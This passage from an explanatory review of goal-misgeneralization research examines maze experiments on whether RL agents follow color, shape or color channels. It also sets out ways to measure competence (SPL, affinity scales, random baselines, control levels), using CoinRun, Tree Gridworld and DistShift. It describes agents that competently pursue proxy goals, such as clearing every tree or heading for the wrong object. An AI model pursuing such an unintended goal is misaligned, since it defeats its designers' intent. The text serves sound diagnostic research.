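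A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference between the objects. It goes to whichever one it can see, and chooses at random if it sees both or neither. Since the gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, the agent will end up at the gem in

50% + ½ × (80% − 50%) = 65%

of them. Visibility could therefore explain part of the distance between an even split and 89%, but probably not all of it. To measure the rest, an experimenter would count only the levels in which both objects are visible.

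The shrinking must often have made the yellow line invisible during training too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned to search for a goal it couldn't see, for example by following the left-hand wall. An agent that comes upon the gem during such a search hasn't chosen it. They also noticed that the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line and that the red line had a few yellow pixels. Those two flaws should have made color a weaker reason to go to the gem, so they don't help explain the result.

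### A smaller maze and a hundred agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the maze to remove these problems. It always has 5 by 5 squares, so each square is about 13 pixels wide in the agent's image and both shapes are clearly visible. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colors, so a yellow gem and a yellow line are exactly the same yellow. They removed dead ends so that the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. Touching either object ends the test episode. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original maze, which let them train over a thousand agents.

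They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, for 10 million steps each, varying only the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial parameters and its training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels with a red line and a yellow gem. They measured each agent's preference as the share of levels in which it reached a given object before the other. They measured its competence as its average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

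The resulting plot shows each agent as a dot, with preference on the vertical axis and episode length on the horizontal axis. An agent that competently follows one feature appears at the left edge, near the top or the bottom. A competent agent with no preference also appears at the left edge, but halfway up. An agent that has lost its skill appears far to the right, where its height is weak evidence of its goal. The plot therefore separates skill from preference, which the single figure of 89% had combined. Average episode length is only a rough measure of skill, because an agent that takes 4 steps in most levels and gets stuck in the others can average 200, which looks worse than random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that this was rare.

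Preference scores also need a baseline for how often an agent reaches an object it is ignoring. As in the CoinRun tests, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this with an invisible object, which an agent stepped on about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line. An agent that pursues only the gem will therefore reach it first in about 80% of levels, so 80% counts as a full preference, and the usable scale runs from 20% to 80%. A score well above 80% suggests that the agent avoids the other object. Some agents trained with a red line scored above 80% for a red line over a blue or green one, possibly because they treated the unfamiliar lines as walls.

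With the larger objects, most of the 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. The tiny, half-invisible objects in the original maze therefore do not fully explain the preference. Several agents were just as skilled but had no preference.

### Color channels

When the experimenters changed the line to green and offered it alongside a yellow gem to the same 100 agents, most stayed competent, but many now went to the line while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents became less competent. If the agents had just learned "go to yellow things", the color of the line should have made little difference.

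Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the pattern to how computers store color. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue one. On a black background, where all values are 0, a yellow line shows up in both the red and green channels, and an agent can find it using either. Nothing in training favors either channel, so the choice can depend on the random seed.

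An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a pure red line on a black background, so when it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it detects only the gem. A green line, however, looks to it exactly like the yellow line from training. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect a red line but not a green one.

To test this account, the experimenters trained 100 more agents in mazes with black backgrounds instead of the original textures. The red-line and green-line tests now gave similar results, which suggests that uneven colors in the textures had caused the earlier difference. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the red line had lost some skill, while those that preferred the green line had not. The experimenters suspect that the color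 of the walls or the mouse is responsible.

If the account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since in both cases they can't detect red. Across the 100 agents, a straight-line fit to one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected. It may also overstate the support for their account, because both tests include a red line, and any agent that tends to avoid red lines, for whatever reason, will score high on both.

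A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel but still chooses the line must also be using shape, or something correlated with shape, such as the number of bright pixels. One agent trained on black backgrounds preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for lines with a weaker preference for green.

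One result doesn't fit the account well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents went to each. The yellow line looks exactly like the training line in the red channel, so an agent using only that channel should have gone to it. They say they can't explain this result. Perhaps the green part of the yellow line made some agents avoid it, as green and blue lines seem to have done in their other tests of these agents, but they did not check.

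The channel account also complicates the diagnosis of the original failure. An agent that goes to the yellow gem because it can't detect the red line is competently reaching the only goal-like object it perceives, so its apparent preference for color over shape is partly a limit on its perception. A control level containing only a red line would help test whether the agent can detect the line. If the agent reaches it quickly, it can detect the line, and its choice of the gem in the main test would be a real preference. If the agent wanders for about 96 steps, it probably hasn't detected the line.

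### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed isolated dots in many of their plots. To look for more, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so agents could solve the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels for each of 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behavior.

Most of the behaviors found in these tests did not show up in training. Agent 439 (the number is its random seed) was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. Agents 56 and 3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent 2505 had no color preference and was competent in every test. Agent 9510 lost much of its skill when a level contained two white lines, although it had trained on a white line. Agent 2875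 did worse than a random agent when both lines appeared in only one channel.

Anyone who searches 512 agents for odd behavior will find some by chance. But each test used 1,000 levels, which keeps the sampling error below two percentage points, so the large differences are real properties of these agents. How often such agents occur is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

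Some agents had also learned to explore effectively without seeing a goal. In mazes where both objects were invisible, a few agents that had trained with a yellow line took an average of 38 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent can therefore reach an object fairly quickly without detecting it. A test of whether an agent is heading for an object it sees should compare its performance with both a random agent's and its own when the objects are invisible.

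### Preferences among 276 pairs of objects

Testing a single pair of objects can't show whether color or shape matters more in general, because the answer may depend on the particular color and shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied both, combining three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) for 12 possible goal objects. The mazes had 8 by 8 squares of 16 by 16 pixels each, with walls on about a fifth of the squares. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ended after 200 steps.

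Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents, which together with the original 12 made 108 for the main analysis. The tests added one color, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

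In each episode, the agent reached one object, reached the other, or reached neither within 200 steps. Recording the last outcome matters because the ratio between the first two doesn't show how often the agent reached either object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about image classifiers. A network that recognizes the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape-bias score as one that recognizes them in 80% and 20%, though the first network makes far less use of either feature.

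To summarize the choices, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players. Each object has a score V for a given agent, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Only differences between scores matter, so the experimenters can choose the zero point. They treat "neither" as another competitor and set its score to 0. An object has a positive score if the agent reaches that object more often than it runs out of time, counting only those two outcomes.

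Suppose an agent with a red cross and a blue ring in front of it reaches the cross in 60 episodes, the ring in 20 and neither in 20. Leaving out one outcome at a time gives three comparisons. The cross wins 60 of 80 episodes, or 75%, against both the ring and "neither", and the ring ties with "neither". A 75% probability corresponds to a difference of 191 points, so with "neither" fixed at 0, the cross scores 191 and the ring scores 0. Another agent might reach the cross 6 times, the ring twice and neither 92 times. The cross is still 191 points ahead of the ring, but the scores are now −474 and −665, which shows that this agent seldom goes to either object.

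The scores also predict choices that weren't used to calculate them. Suppose the first agent's choices in other pairs give a black plus a score of −191. The cross then scores 382 points higher, so the agent should choose it over the plus about 90% of the time. If the agent chose the plus more often than the cross, no single ranking would describe its behavior.

Brown and Young checked this by dividing each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, calculating scores from three and predicting the choices in the fourth. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is an average over almost 300 agents, not just the 108 in the main analysis, and many of them had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10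 percentage points. Excluding these near-ties is reasonable because a 10-point difference over 100 episodes could easily be chance, but the remaining pairs are easier to predict.

The result shows that the agents' choices are orderly in situations that training never covered, but not that a preference for colors or shapes produced the order. An agent that detects some objects more easily than others would also have a stable ranking, with the conspicuous objects at the top. The scores also aren't corrected for accidental contact. A "neither" outcome may mean that the agent wasn't interested in the objects or that it got stuck, and only its path would show which.

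### Mostly shape, with exceptions

To compare features, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given color or shape. Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents trained with a cross had the strongest preference for their training shape, while black had the least influence of any feature. The walls were black, so an agent that went toward black things would often have gone the wrong way.

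The pattern did not hold for every object. The agent trained with a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained with a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. If the experimenters had trained only with the red diamond, they would have concluded that color dominates.

A model that they fitted to the preferences of all 298 agents reproduces this reversal. It treats the value of an object as the value of its color plus the value of its shape, and simulates how training raises these values. A table M records, for each pair of features, how strongly training on one raises the value of the other. For an agent that starts without preferences and trains on an object g until the values settle, the value of another object h, as a share of the value of g, is

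M(h, g) / M(g, g),

where M(h, g) is the sum of the four entries that link the color and shape of h to the color and shape of g.

The published entries imply that an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross at 63% of the original and a red ring at 25%. An agent trained on a red diamond values a blue diamond at 42% and a red ring at 47%, so it slightly favors the object that matches in color. The two agents differ because the entry for diamond with itself (3.5) is smaller than the entry for red with itself (4.5), while the entry for cross with itself is larger (8.9). These percentages are approximate because the fitted model starts from slightly negative values and simulates a limited amount of training. On the data that Brown and Young fitted it to, the model predicts the more popular object in 79% to 88% of clear-cut pairs, depending on whether the calculation includes episodes in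 which the agent reached neither object.

Earlier training also changed which feature an agent followed. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross, because it already went to red objects and could solve the new task by continuing to do so. Two agents that finish training on the same goal can therefore behave differently in a cue-conflict test.

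### Why the studies disagree

The three maze studies reached different conclusions about color and shape, but they also used different objects, images and networks.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of color and shape |
| Maze size in squares | 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 | 5 by 5 | 8 by 8 |
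| Width of a square in the agent's image | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million per stage |
| Apparent guide to the goal | Color | A color channel that varies with the seed | Mostly shape |

Low image resolution may explain some of the agents' preference for color over shape, but it can't explain all of it. In the largest original mazes, a diagonal line and a gem each consisted of one to four pixels, so their shapes couldn't differ much and an agent could distinguish them mainly by color. But most agents in the 5-by-5 maze also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, even though the shapes there were easy to tell apart.

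The choice of colors probably matters too. Yellow uses two color channels, so a red line shares only one of them with the training object, while a yellow gem shares both. Brown and Young drew red, blue and green objects each in a single channel. They did not test which channels their agents relied on, so some of the preferences they classify as shape or color could also depend on channels.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that the amount of each feature in the picture also affects the result. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) describes a well-known test of this kind, in which a standard network classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. The same kind of network learned to rely on shape when trained on pictures with altered textures.

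Later work found that such pictures often contain more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that fading out the background texture around the object reduced the network's preference for texture proportionally. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports the same effect in every model tested, but also that people choose by shape even in the original pictures, so the imbalance doesn't explain all of the difference between networks and people. Kim and colleagues found that people often couldn't agree on what the textures in the original pictures were. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape.

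In the mazes, a gem probably covers more pixels than a thin diagonal line, which would explain why it survived shrinking more often. A yellow gem may therefore attract an agent partly because more of it is visible. Matching the number of colored pixels in the two objects would be a simple way to check this, but none of the three maze studies did so. The strong effect of the cross in Brown and Young's study could have a similar cause.

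Brown and Young attribute the importance of shape to their use of a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and point out that Ritter and colleagues had found a shape bias in such networks. But the agents that went to the yellow gem also had convolutional networks, though of a different design, so the network type alone can't determine the result.

An older experiment with a reinforcement learning agent points to the training tasks instead. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained an agent to follow one-word instructions by walking up to one of two objects in a 3D room. Some words named colors and others shapes. A made-up word such as "dax" was always paired with one object, for instance a black pencil, whose color and shape appeared nowhere else in training. In the test, the agent was given the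 word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

An agent that had learned eight color words and no shape words chose by color, and so did an agent that had learned eight of each. Only an agent that had learned 20 shape words and no color words clearly chose by shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that color is easier to learn because it is directly present in the pixel values, while a network has to work out shape from many pixels. They conclude that the mix of training tasks, more than the convolutional design, determines which feature the agent uses. This agrees with the effect of earlier training in the two-stage agents, but neither experiment explains why agents trained on a single object, without any words, favored shape in one maze and color in another.

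### What one training run can show

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's green-line test shows why a single agent is weak evidence about a training method. All 100 agents had the same goal, network and number of training steps, and most stayed competent, yet some went to the line and others to the gem. Anyone who trained only one would have reported a clear preference for color or for shape, depending on the seed. Ritter and colleagues had similarly found that image classifiers differing only in their seed varied greatly in how strongly they favored shape, although they classified ordinary photographs almost equally well.

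A single run can still show that a training method can produce a certain behavior, and the agent's own behavior is what matters to someone about to use that agent. But one run can't show how often the method produces the behavior. If 70% of seeds lead to agents that follow color, five agents with different seeds will all follow color about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the method always has this result. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds, which makes a fluke unlikely but doesn't rule out a sizable minority of seeds whose agents would have gone to the red line.

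Brown and Young used one seed for each sequence of training goals. They argue that their many related sequences serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds, which is partly true for averages over many agents. But all 96 two-stage agents were made by further training copies of the 12 single-stage agents. If one of those 12 had an unusual preference because of its seed, the eight agents trained from it could have kept that preference, especially since early preferences tend to persist. The contrast between the red cross and the red diamond comes from one single-stage agent for each, so it could reflect the seeds as well as the shapes. Training ten agents with different seeds for each of the 12 objects would take 120 runs, little more than the 108 in the main analysis, and would show how much of the difference between objects remains across seeds.

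## Measuring whether the agent is still competent

An agent can earn low reward on the intended goal and still be skilled. To test whether it is, experimenters need to measure how efficiently it reaches targets, whether or not the designers wanted it to reach them. They also need baselines, because even an agent that moves at random sometimes reaches targets.

### Outcomes, survival and episode length

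The simplest measure is how often the agent reaches the intended target, the proxy target or neither across the distinguishing levels. If the episode continues after the first contact, the agent may reach both, and the experimenter should record the order. Frequent visits to the proxy target suggest a competent agent with the wrong goal, while often reaching neither target suggests lost skill.

The "neither" category covers several failures. The agent may have died, got stuck against a wall, or run out of time while heading for something the experimenter hadn't considered. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted death and getting stuck together. Separate counts would be more informative, since an agent that mistimes its jumps has a different problem from one that stands still.

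Survival is a useful measure of competence because most goals require it. If an agent avoids monsters on the test levels as reliably as it did in training, it has kept that part of its skill, whatever goal it is pursuing. But survival is a weak measure where an agent can stay safe by doing nothing. In Monster Gridworld it can't, because the monsters chase it, and it can't simply outrun them because each remaining monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn.

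Episode length is harder to interpret without the outcome, because an episode can be short when the agent succeeds quickly or dies quickly. It worked as a measure of competence in the color and shape study because reaching either object ended the episode.

### Success weighted by path length

Path efficiency measures how directly the agent traveled. Researchers who build agents to find their way through simulated homes and offices have a standard way of combining it with success. A working group of these researchers, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

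SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ).

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the target, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. The shortest path goes around walls, so it can be much longer than the straight-line distance. An episode scores 1 if the agent reaches the target by the shortest path, 0.5 if it takes a path twice as long, and 0 if it fails. The "max" keeps the score from exceeding 1 when the agent is allowed to stop near the target and so walks slightly less than the full distance. SPL remains in use, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric.

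To diagnose a failure in a new environment, an experimenter can calculate SPL twice from the same episodes, once for the intended target and once for the proxy target. A low score on the intended target with a high score on the proxy target suggests competent pursuit of the proxy goal. Two low scores suggest that the agent has lost skill or is pursuing a proxy goal that nobody has identified.

This use differs from what Anderson and colleagues intended. They wanted the agent to take a special "DONE" action to signal that it had finished, and they counted an episode as a success only if the agent was near the target at that moment. Without this rule, an agent could get credit for reaching the target by accident. Most agents in goal misgeneralization experiments have no such action, so the experimenter has to count the first contact with each target and use the ignoring baseline to account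 for accidental contacts.

SPL alone also doesn't distinguish an agent that often fails from one that succeeds by inefficient routes. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds in half of its episodes by the shortest path, and another that always succeeds but walks twice as far as it needs to. Both have an SPL of 0.5, though the first may be failing completely in half of the levels. Experimenters should therefore report the success rate and the path efficiency of successful episodes alongside SPL.

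*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) describes two more weaknesses of SPL. It ignores turning in place and is stricter on short paths than on long ones. Four wasted steps reduce the score to 0.5 when the target is four steps away, but only to 0.91 when it is 40 steps away. If the corner is usually much farther from the mouse than the cheese, a somewhat clumsy mouse will score higher for the corner just because of the distance. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing levels in which the two targets are about equally far away.

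*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that SPL doesn't penalize pausing, and that the shortest path isn't always the fastest for a robot that has to slow down for tight turns. An agent that pauses for 200 steps and then walks straight to the corner gets a perfect score. Counting time steps as well as distance would reveal the pause.

### Ten invented episodes

The following numbers are invented to show how the measures work together. A mouse has trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-left corner. The experimenter tests it in ten new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and lets each episode run for 100 steps even if the mouse eats the cheese. Every route to the corner requires several turns. A dash means the mouse never reached the target.

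| Level | Shortest path to cheese | Steps taken to cheese | Cheese score | Shortest path to corner | Steps taken to corner | Corner score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | – | 0 | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | – | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | – | 0 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 0 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | – | 0 | 11 | – | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
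| 9 | 11 | – | 0 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 0 | 12 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Mean (SPL) | | | 0.20 | | | 0.84 |

The mouse reached the corner in nine levels, and in two of those it also reached the cheese. In level 7, it reached neither.

Suppose a mouse that moves at random reaches the corner in 10% of its episodes in these mazes. If that rate held in every level, its chance of reaching the corner in at least nine out of ten episodes would be about 1 in 100 million, so the trained mouse is clearly not moving at random.

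Suppose the random mouse reaches the cheese 15% of the time and the trained mouse 20%. The trained mouse could score slightly higher without any interest in the cheese, because a mouse with somewhere to go covers more ground than one that wanders and so touches more things by accident. The right comparison is the ignoring baseline, where the experimenter makes the cheese invisible and runs the same mouse in the same mazes. The mouse takes the same path as before in all ten, crossing the cheese's square in levels 3 and 8. Seeing the cheese made no difference, so both contacts were accidental.

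The mouse's behavior is goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, and the proxy goal is the corner or something close to it. Ten levels are enough to show that the mouse is competent, but not that it always ignores the cheese. Even if the two paths are identical in all ten pairs, the cheese could affect the route in up to about a quarter of such levels.

### Control levels

The mouse may have got stuck in level 7 because the cheese was in an unfamiliar place, or because it can't handle that maze. To find out which, the experimenter can run a control level that keeps the same walls but puts the cheese back in the corner, which removes the conflict between the goals. If the mouse gets stuck again, it can't handle the maze. If it reaches the corner, moving the cheese disrupted its behavior in level 7, and that one episode was a capability failure in an otherwise competent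 agent.

Control levels like this one show whether the mouse can still navigate, but not whether it could reach cheese elsewhere. To test that, the experimenter has to remove the proxy target and leave only the intended one. This is easy when the proxy target is an object, such as the yellow gem. It is harder when the target is a place, since every maze has a top-left corner, but the experimenter could wall the corner off.

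If the agent reaches the intended target quickly in such a level, and much more often than it reaches an invisible one, it can both detect the target and get to it. It then meets Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization without retraining, because it has already shown the required capability. If it fails, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to see the target, or may see it but have no tendency to approach it. Further training could still reveal the capability.

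A third kind of control changes the starting point. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world, with a policy that has learned to go from a fixed start to a fixed goal. If the policy goes to the old location after the goal has moved, it has misgeneralized its goal, but if it gets stuck when only the start has moved, it had memorized a route. Moving only the start leaves the goal at its old location, so a failure in this test suggests a lack of skill.

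### Scores below the random baseline

An agent can also show skill by scoring well below chance. Suppose an agent faces 20 pairs of doors, and in each pair one door earns +1 and the other −1. An agent that guesses will average about 0. If the agent chooses the wrong door 18 times, it probably isn't guessing, since guessing would produce a result that bad only about once in 5,000 attempts. The agent has to tell the doors apart as well as one that chooses the right door 18 times.

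The same reasoning applies to the colored-spheres agent. To score so far below zero, it had to use information about which spheres were wrong, which it got from the anti-expert.

A score below the random baseline isn't always evidence of skill. In the invented mazes, a random mouse finds the cheese 15% of the time, while a mouse that never moves finds it 0% of the time. In a level with a cliff, an agent that always walks forward may die more often than one that moves at random. Inferring skill is therefore safe only when the agent also does worse than simple fixed policies, such as standing still or repeating one action. The spheres agent does worse than at least the first of these, standing still.

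### Comparison agents in Monster Gridworld

Random agents also show what indifference to an object looks like. In Monster Gridworld, where an agent needs shields only while there are monsters, Shah and colleagues compared agents trained on 25-step and 200-step episodes with an agent that moved at random. After the monsters were gone, the 200-step agent collected shields at about the same rate as the random one, so it was no longer going out of its way to get them. The 25-step agent continued to collect more. Without the random agent for comparison, an observer could mistake the 200-step agent's accidental pickups for a weaker version of the 25-step agent's proxy goal.

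The 200-step agent is an example of competent pursuit of the intended goal in the same world, with the same network design. The two comparisons give a scale on which to place the 25-step agent's behavior.

They trained ten agents for each episode length, each for at least 3 billion steps. They then dropped the best and worst and tested the other eight in 100 episodes of 200 steps. Dropping the extremes makes the averages more stable, but it also removes the agents most likely to have lost their skill or learned an unusual goal.

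The design does not rule out that an unfamiliar shield count could affect the agent's behavior. Late in a long episode, the monsters are gone, but the agent may also be carrying more shields than it usually held in training, and its observation includes that number. Starting an episode with no monsters and with the agent carrying no shields would separate the two changes.

### The affinity scale in Tree Gridworld

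Tree Gridworld, from the same paper, turns comparison agents into a formula. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid earns +1 for each tree it chops down. It learns continuously, with no resets and no separate test phase. While fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one appears at each step with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10)),

where n is the number of trees standing, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees left, the probability is about 0.29, and with one left it is about 0.09. With none left, the average wait for a new tree is a million steps. The best policy is therefore to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. The proxy goal is to chop as fast as possible. At first the agent is so clumsy that both goals require the same thing, which is to get better at chopping.

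Shah and colleagues ran the agent in 256 copies of this world. Once it had learned to chop well, it cleared all the trees in most of them, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. From the reward alone, the agent might seem to have forgotten how to chop. To measure its skill separately, they took copies of the policy from different points in training and ran each for 200 steps in a world where trees grew back at once, so the number of trees stayed at n. They then calculated the policy's affinity for trees:

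a = (ρ_agent − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random).

Each ρ is a total reward with n trees. The random agent scores 0, and a greedy policy that always goes for trees scores 1. In a made-up example where the random agent chops 5 trees, the greedy policy 85 and the trained agent 45, the trained agent's affinity is (45 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 0.5. A negative value would mean that the trained agent chops fewer trees than the random agent.

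Shortly before the trees ran out, the agent had a clear affinity for them even when only one to three were left. By the end of training, its affinity was close to zero with up to six trees and rose sharply with seven or more. The high affinity with seven or more trees shows that the agent could still chop and was leaving the trees alone when they were scarce. The near-zero affinity with six trees, measured alone, would look like incompetence. Measuring the same skill under several conditions therefore serves the same purpose as a control level.

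Shah and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the scale. They placed the test trees at random, but in the continuous run the agent chops nearby trees first, so the remaining trees tend to be far away. Their affinity plot also comes from one randomly chosen run, though they report the same pattern with other seeds.

The affinity scores show that the agent was good at chopping when it destroyed the trees, which satisfies the looser definition of goal misgeneralization. They don't show that it could quickly have learned to chop sustainably, as the stricter definition requires. It did learn this eventually, and the long delay is only weak evidence that it couldn't have learned quickly, because an agent with almost no trees has little to learn from.

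The same formula can be applied to other experiments, such as Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun test. If the random rightward program scores 0 and the agent retrained to seek coins scores 1, the ordinary agent's affinity for coins is about 0.22. It may score higher than the random program only because it survives better.

### How averages and layouts mislead

In the invented table, the mouse takes an average of 24.2 steps to reach the corner if the stuck episode counts as 100 steps. Leaving out that episode reduces the average to 15.8, and the median over all ten is 15. A mouse that took about 24 steps in every level would have the same average, but it would be slightly slow everywhere rather than quick in nine levels and stuck in one. Anderson and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of path efficiency along with SPL, and checking that distribution is the best way to notice a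 few stuck episodes.

Averages from few episodes are also imprecise, because each failure counts as zero. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, with a path efficiency of 0.9 when it does. The standard error of its average SPL is about 0.14 after 10 episodes and 0.045 after 100. After only 10 episodes each, a difference of 0.1 between two such agents could easily be due to chance.

No fixed SPL value separates competent agents from incompetent ones. Anderson and colleagues considered 0.5 good in complex buildings that the agent hadn't seen before, and suggested calibrating the scale by measuring people on the same task. In a small maze that the agent sees from above, 0.5 would be poor. The most relevant standard is usually the agent's own score in new levels of the kind it trained on.

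High path efficiency can be just as misleading as a low average. In an empty room, a program that always moves right takes a shortest path to the right-hand wall every time, so its SPL for that wall is 1, even though it needs no perception or planning. A trained agent with the same score might have kept only a habit of moving in one direction. CoinRun is less open than an empty room, but the random rightward program still reached more than half of the coins there. Path efficiency is evidence of navigation only in levels where moving in a fixed direction fails because the agent has to turn, wait or go around something. The experimenter can check that it fails by running the one-direction program in the same levels.

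Some agents keep part of their skill. Suppose a mouse has an SPL for the cheese of 0.95 in levels like those in training, 0.70 in new mazes with the cheese in the corner, and 0.20 in the same mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The first drop reflects lost skill, because the cheese was still in the corner and the two goals didn't conflict. The second drop appeared only when the cheese was moved. If the mouse's SPL for the corner stays near 0.70 in those last levels, the wrong goal accounts for most of the second drop. The three scores then describe the mouse better than calling it either incompetent or a case of goal misgeneralization, since each label leaves out one of the drops. If its SPL for the corner also falls, moving the cheese has disrupted its skill, and subtracting the scores can't separate the two causes.

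### A readable agent in DistShift

One recent case study shows how difficult the diagnosis is without these measures. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents it as a way to detect goal misgeneralization by reading an agent's policy. The agent was trained with SYMPOL, a reinforcement learning method whose policies are decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation that ends in an action. Unlike a neural network, a small tree is readable.

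The environment, DistShift, is a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The agent sees only a 3-by-3 patch of squares. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava always in the same place. The agent did well under these conditions. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), where the case study first appeared, reports an average reward of 0.939 over 25 trials, compared with 0.951 for an ordinary neural network.

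Marton found from the tree that the agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall. It had also learned to avoid stepping into lava, but not to get around it. He then tested the agent in levels with the goal and the lava in random positions, where it got stuck. In one published example, it follows the wall until lava blocks the way. In another, it walks past the goal when the goal is directly on its left, then gets stuck at the lava.

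These examples clearly show that the agent fails at the intended goal, but they are much weaker evidence that it competently pursues another one. The case study doesn't count how often the agent reached the goal, the top-right corner or neither in the randomized levels, and it has no random baseline for them. Walking past the goal fits a proxy goal of following the wall, but the agent doesn't achieve that either, because both walks end at the lava. The agent survives, but this shows only that it stops in front of lava.

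Inspecting the tree provides evidence that behavior alone would not, and some of it points toward a capability failure. An agent that has never learned to get around lava lacks a skill that the intended goal requires in many of the new levels. This isn't surprising, because the agent trained on a single layout where a fixed route was enough. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that turns toward an adjacent goal square and solves the levels shown, so a tree can represent a better policy. How quickly the original tree could have learned such a policy is unknown.

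The test also moved both the goal and the lava at once. If only the goal moved, an agent that still walked efficiently to the top-right corner would be showing goal misgeneralization. If only the lava moved, the level would be a control with the goal still in the corner, so getting stuck would be a capability failure. Judging from the rule Marton describes, the agent would probably walk to the empty corner in many levels of the first kind and get stuck in many of the second.

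## Failures caused by what the agent sees

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues show a CoinRun agent whose observations they corrupted by changing the image contrast. They present the result as a capability failure and distinguish it from the behavior of the agent that skillfully runs past the coin. The slides show that changing the contrast can cause a perceptual failure, but they give no scores, so they don't show how often this happens.

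Changed contrast affects the whole image, as the flipped view did for the spheres agent, so the agent's incompetence is easy to notice. A narrower loss of vision is harder to recognize. If low contrast hid the coin but not the platforms and monsters, the agent might still run skillfully to the end of the level, just like an agent that had learned to go right. Conversely, an agent that sees the coin and ignores it can be mistaken for one that doesn't see it.

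### What each visual problem predicts

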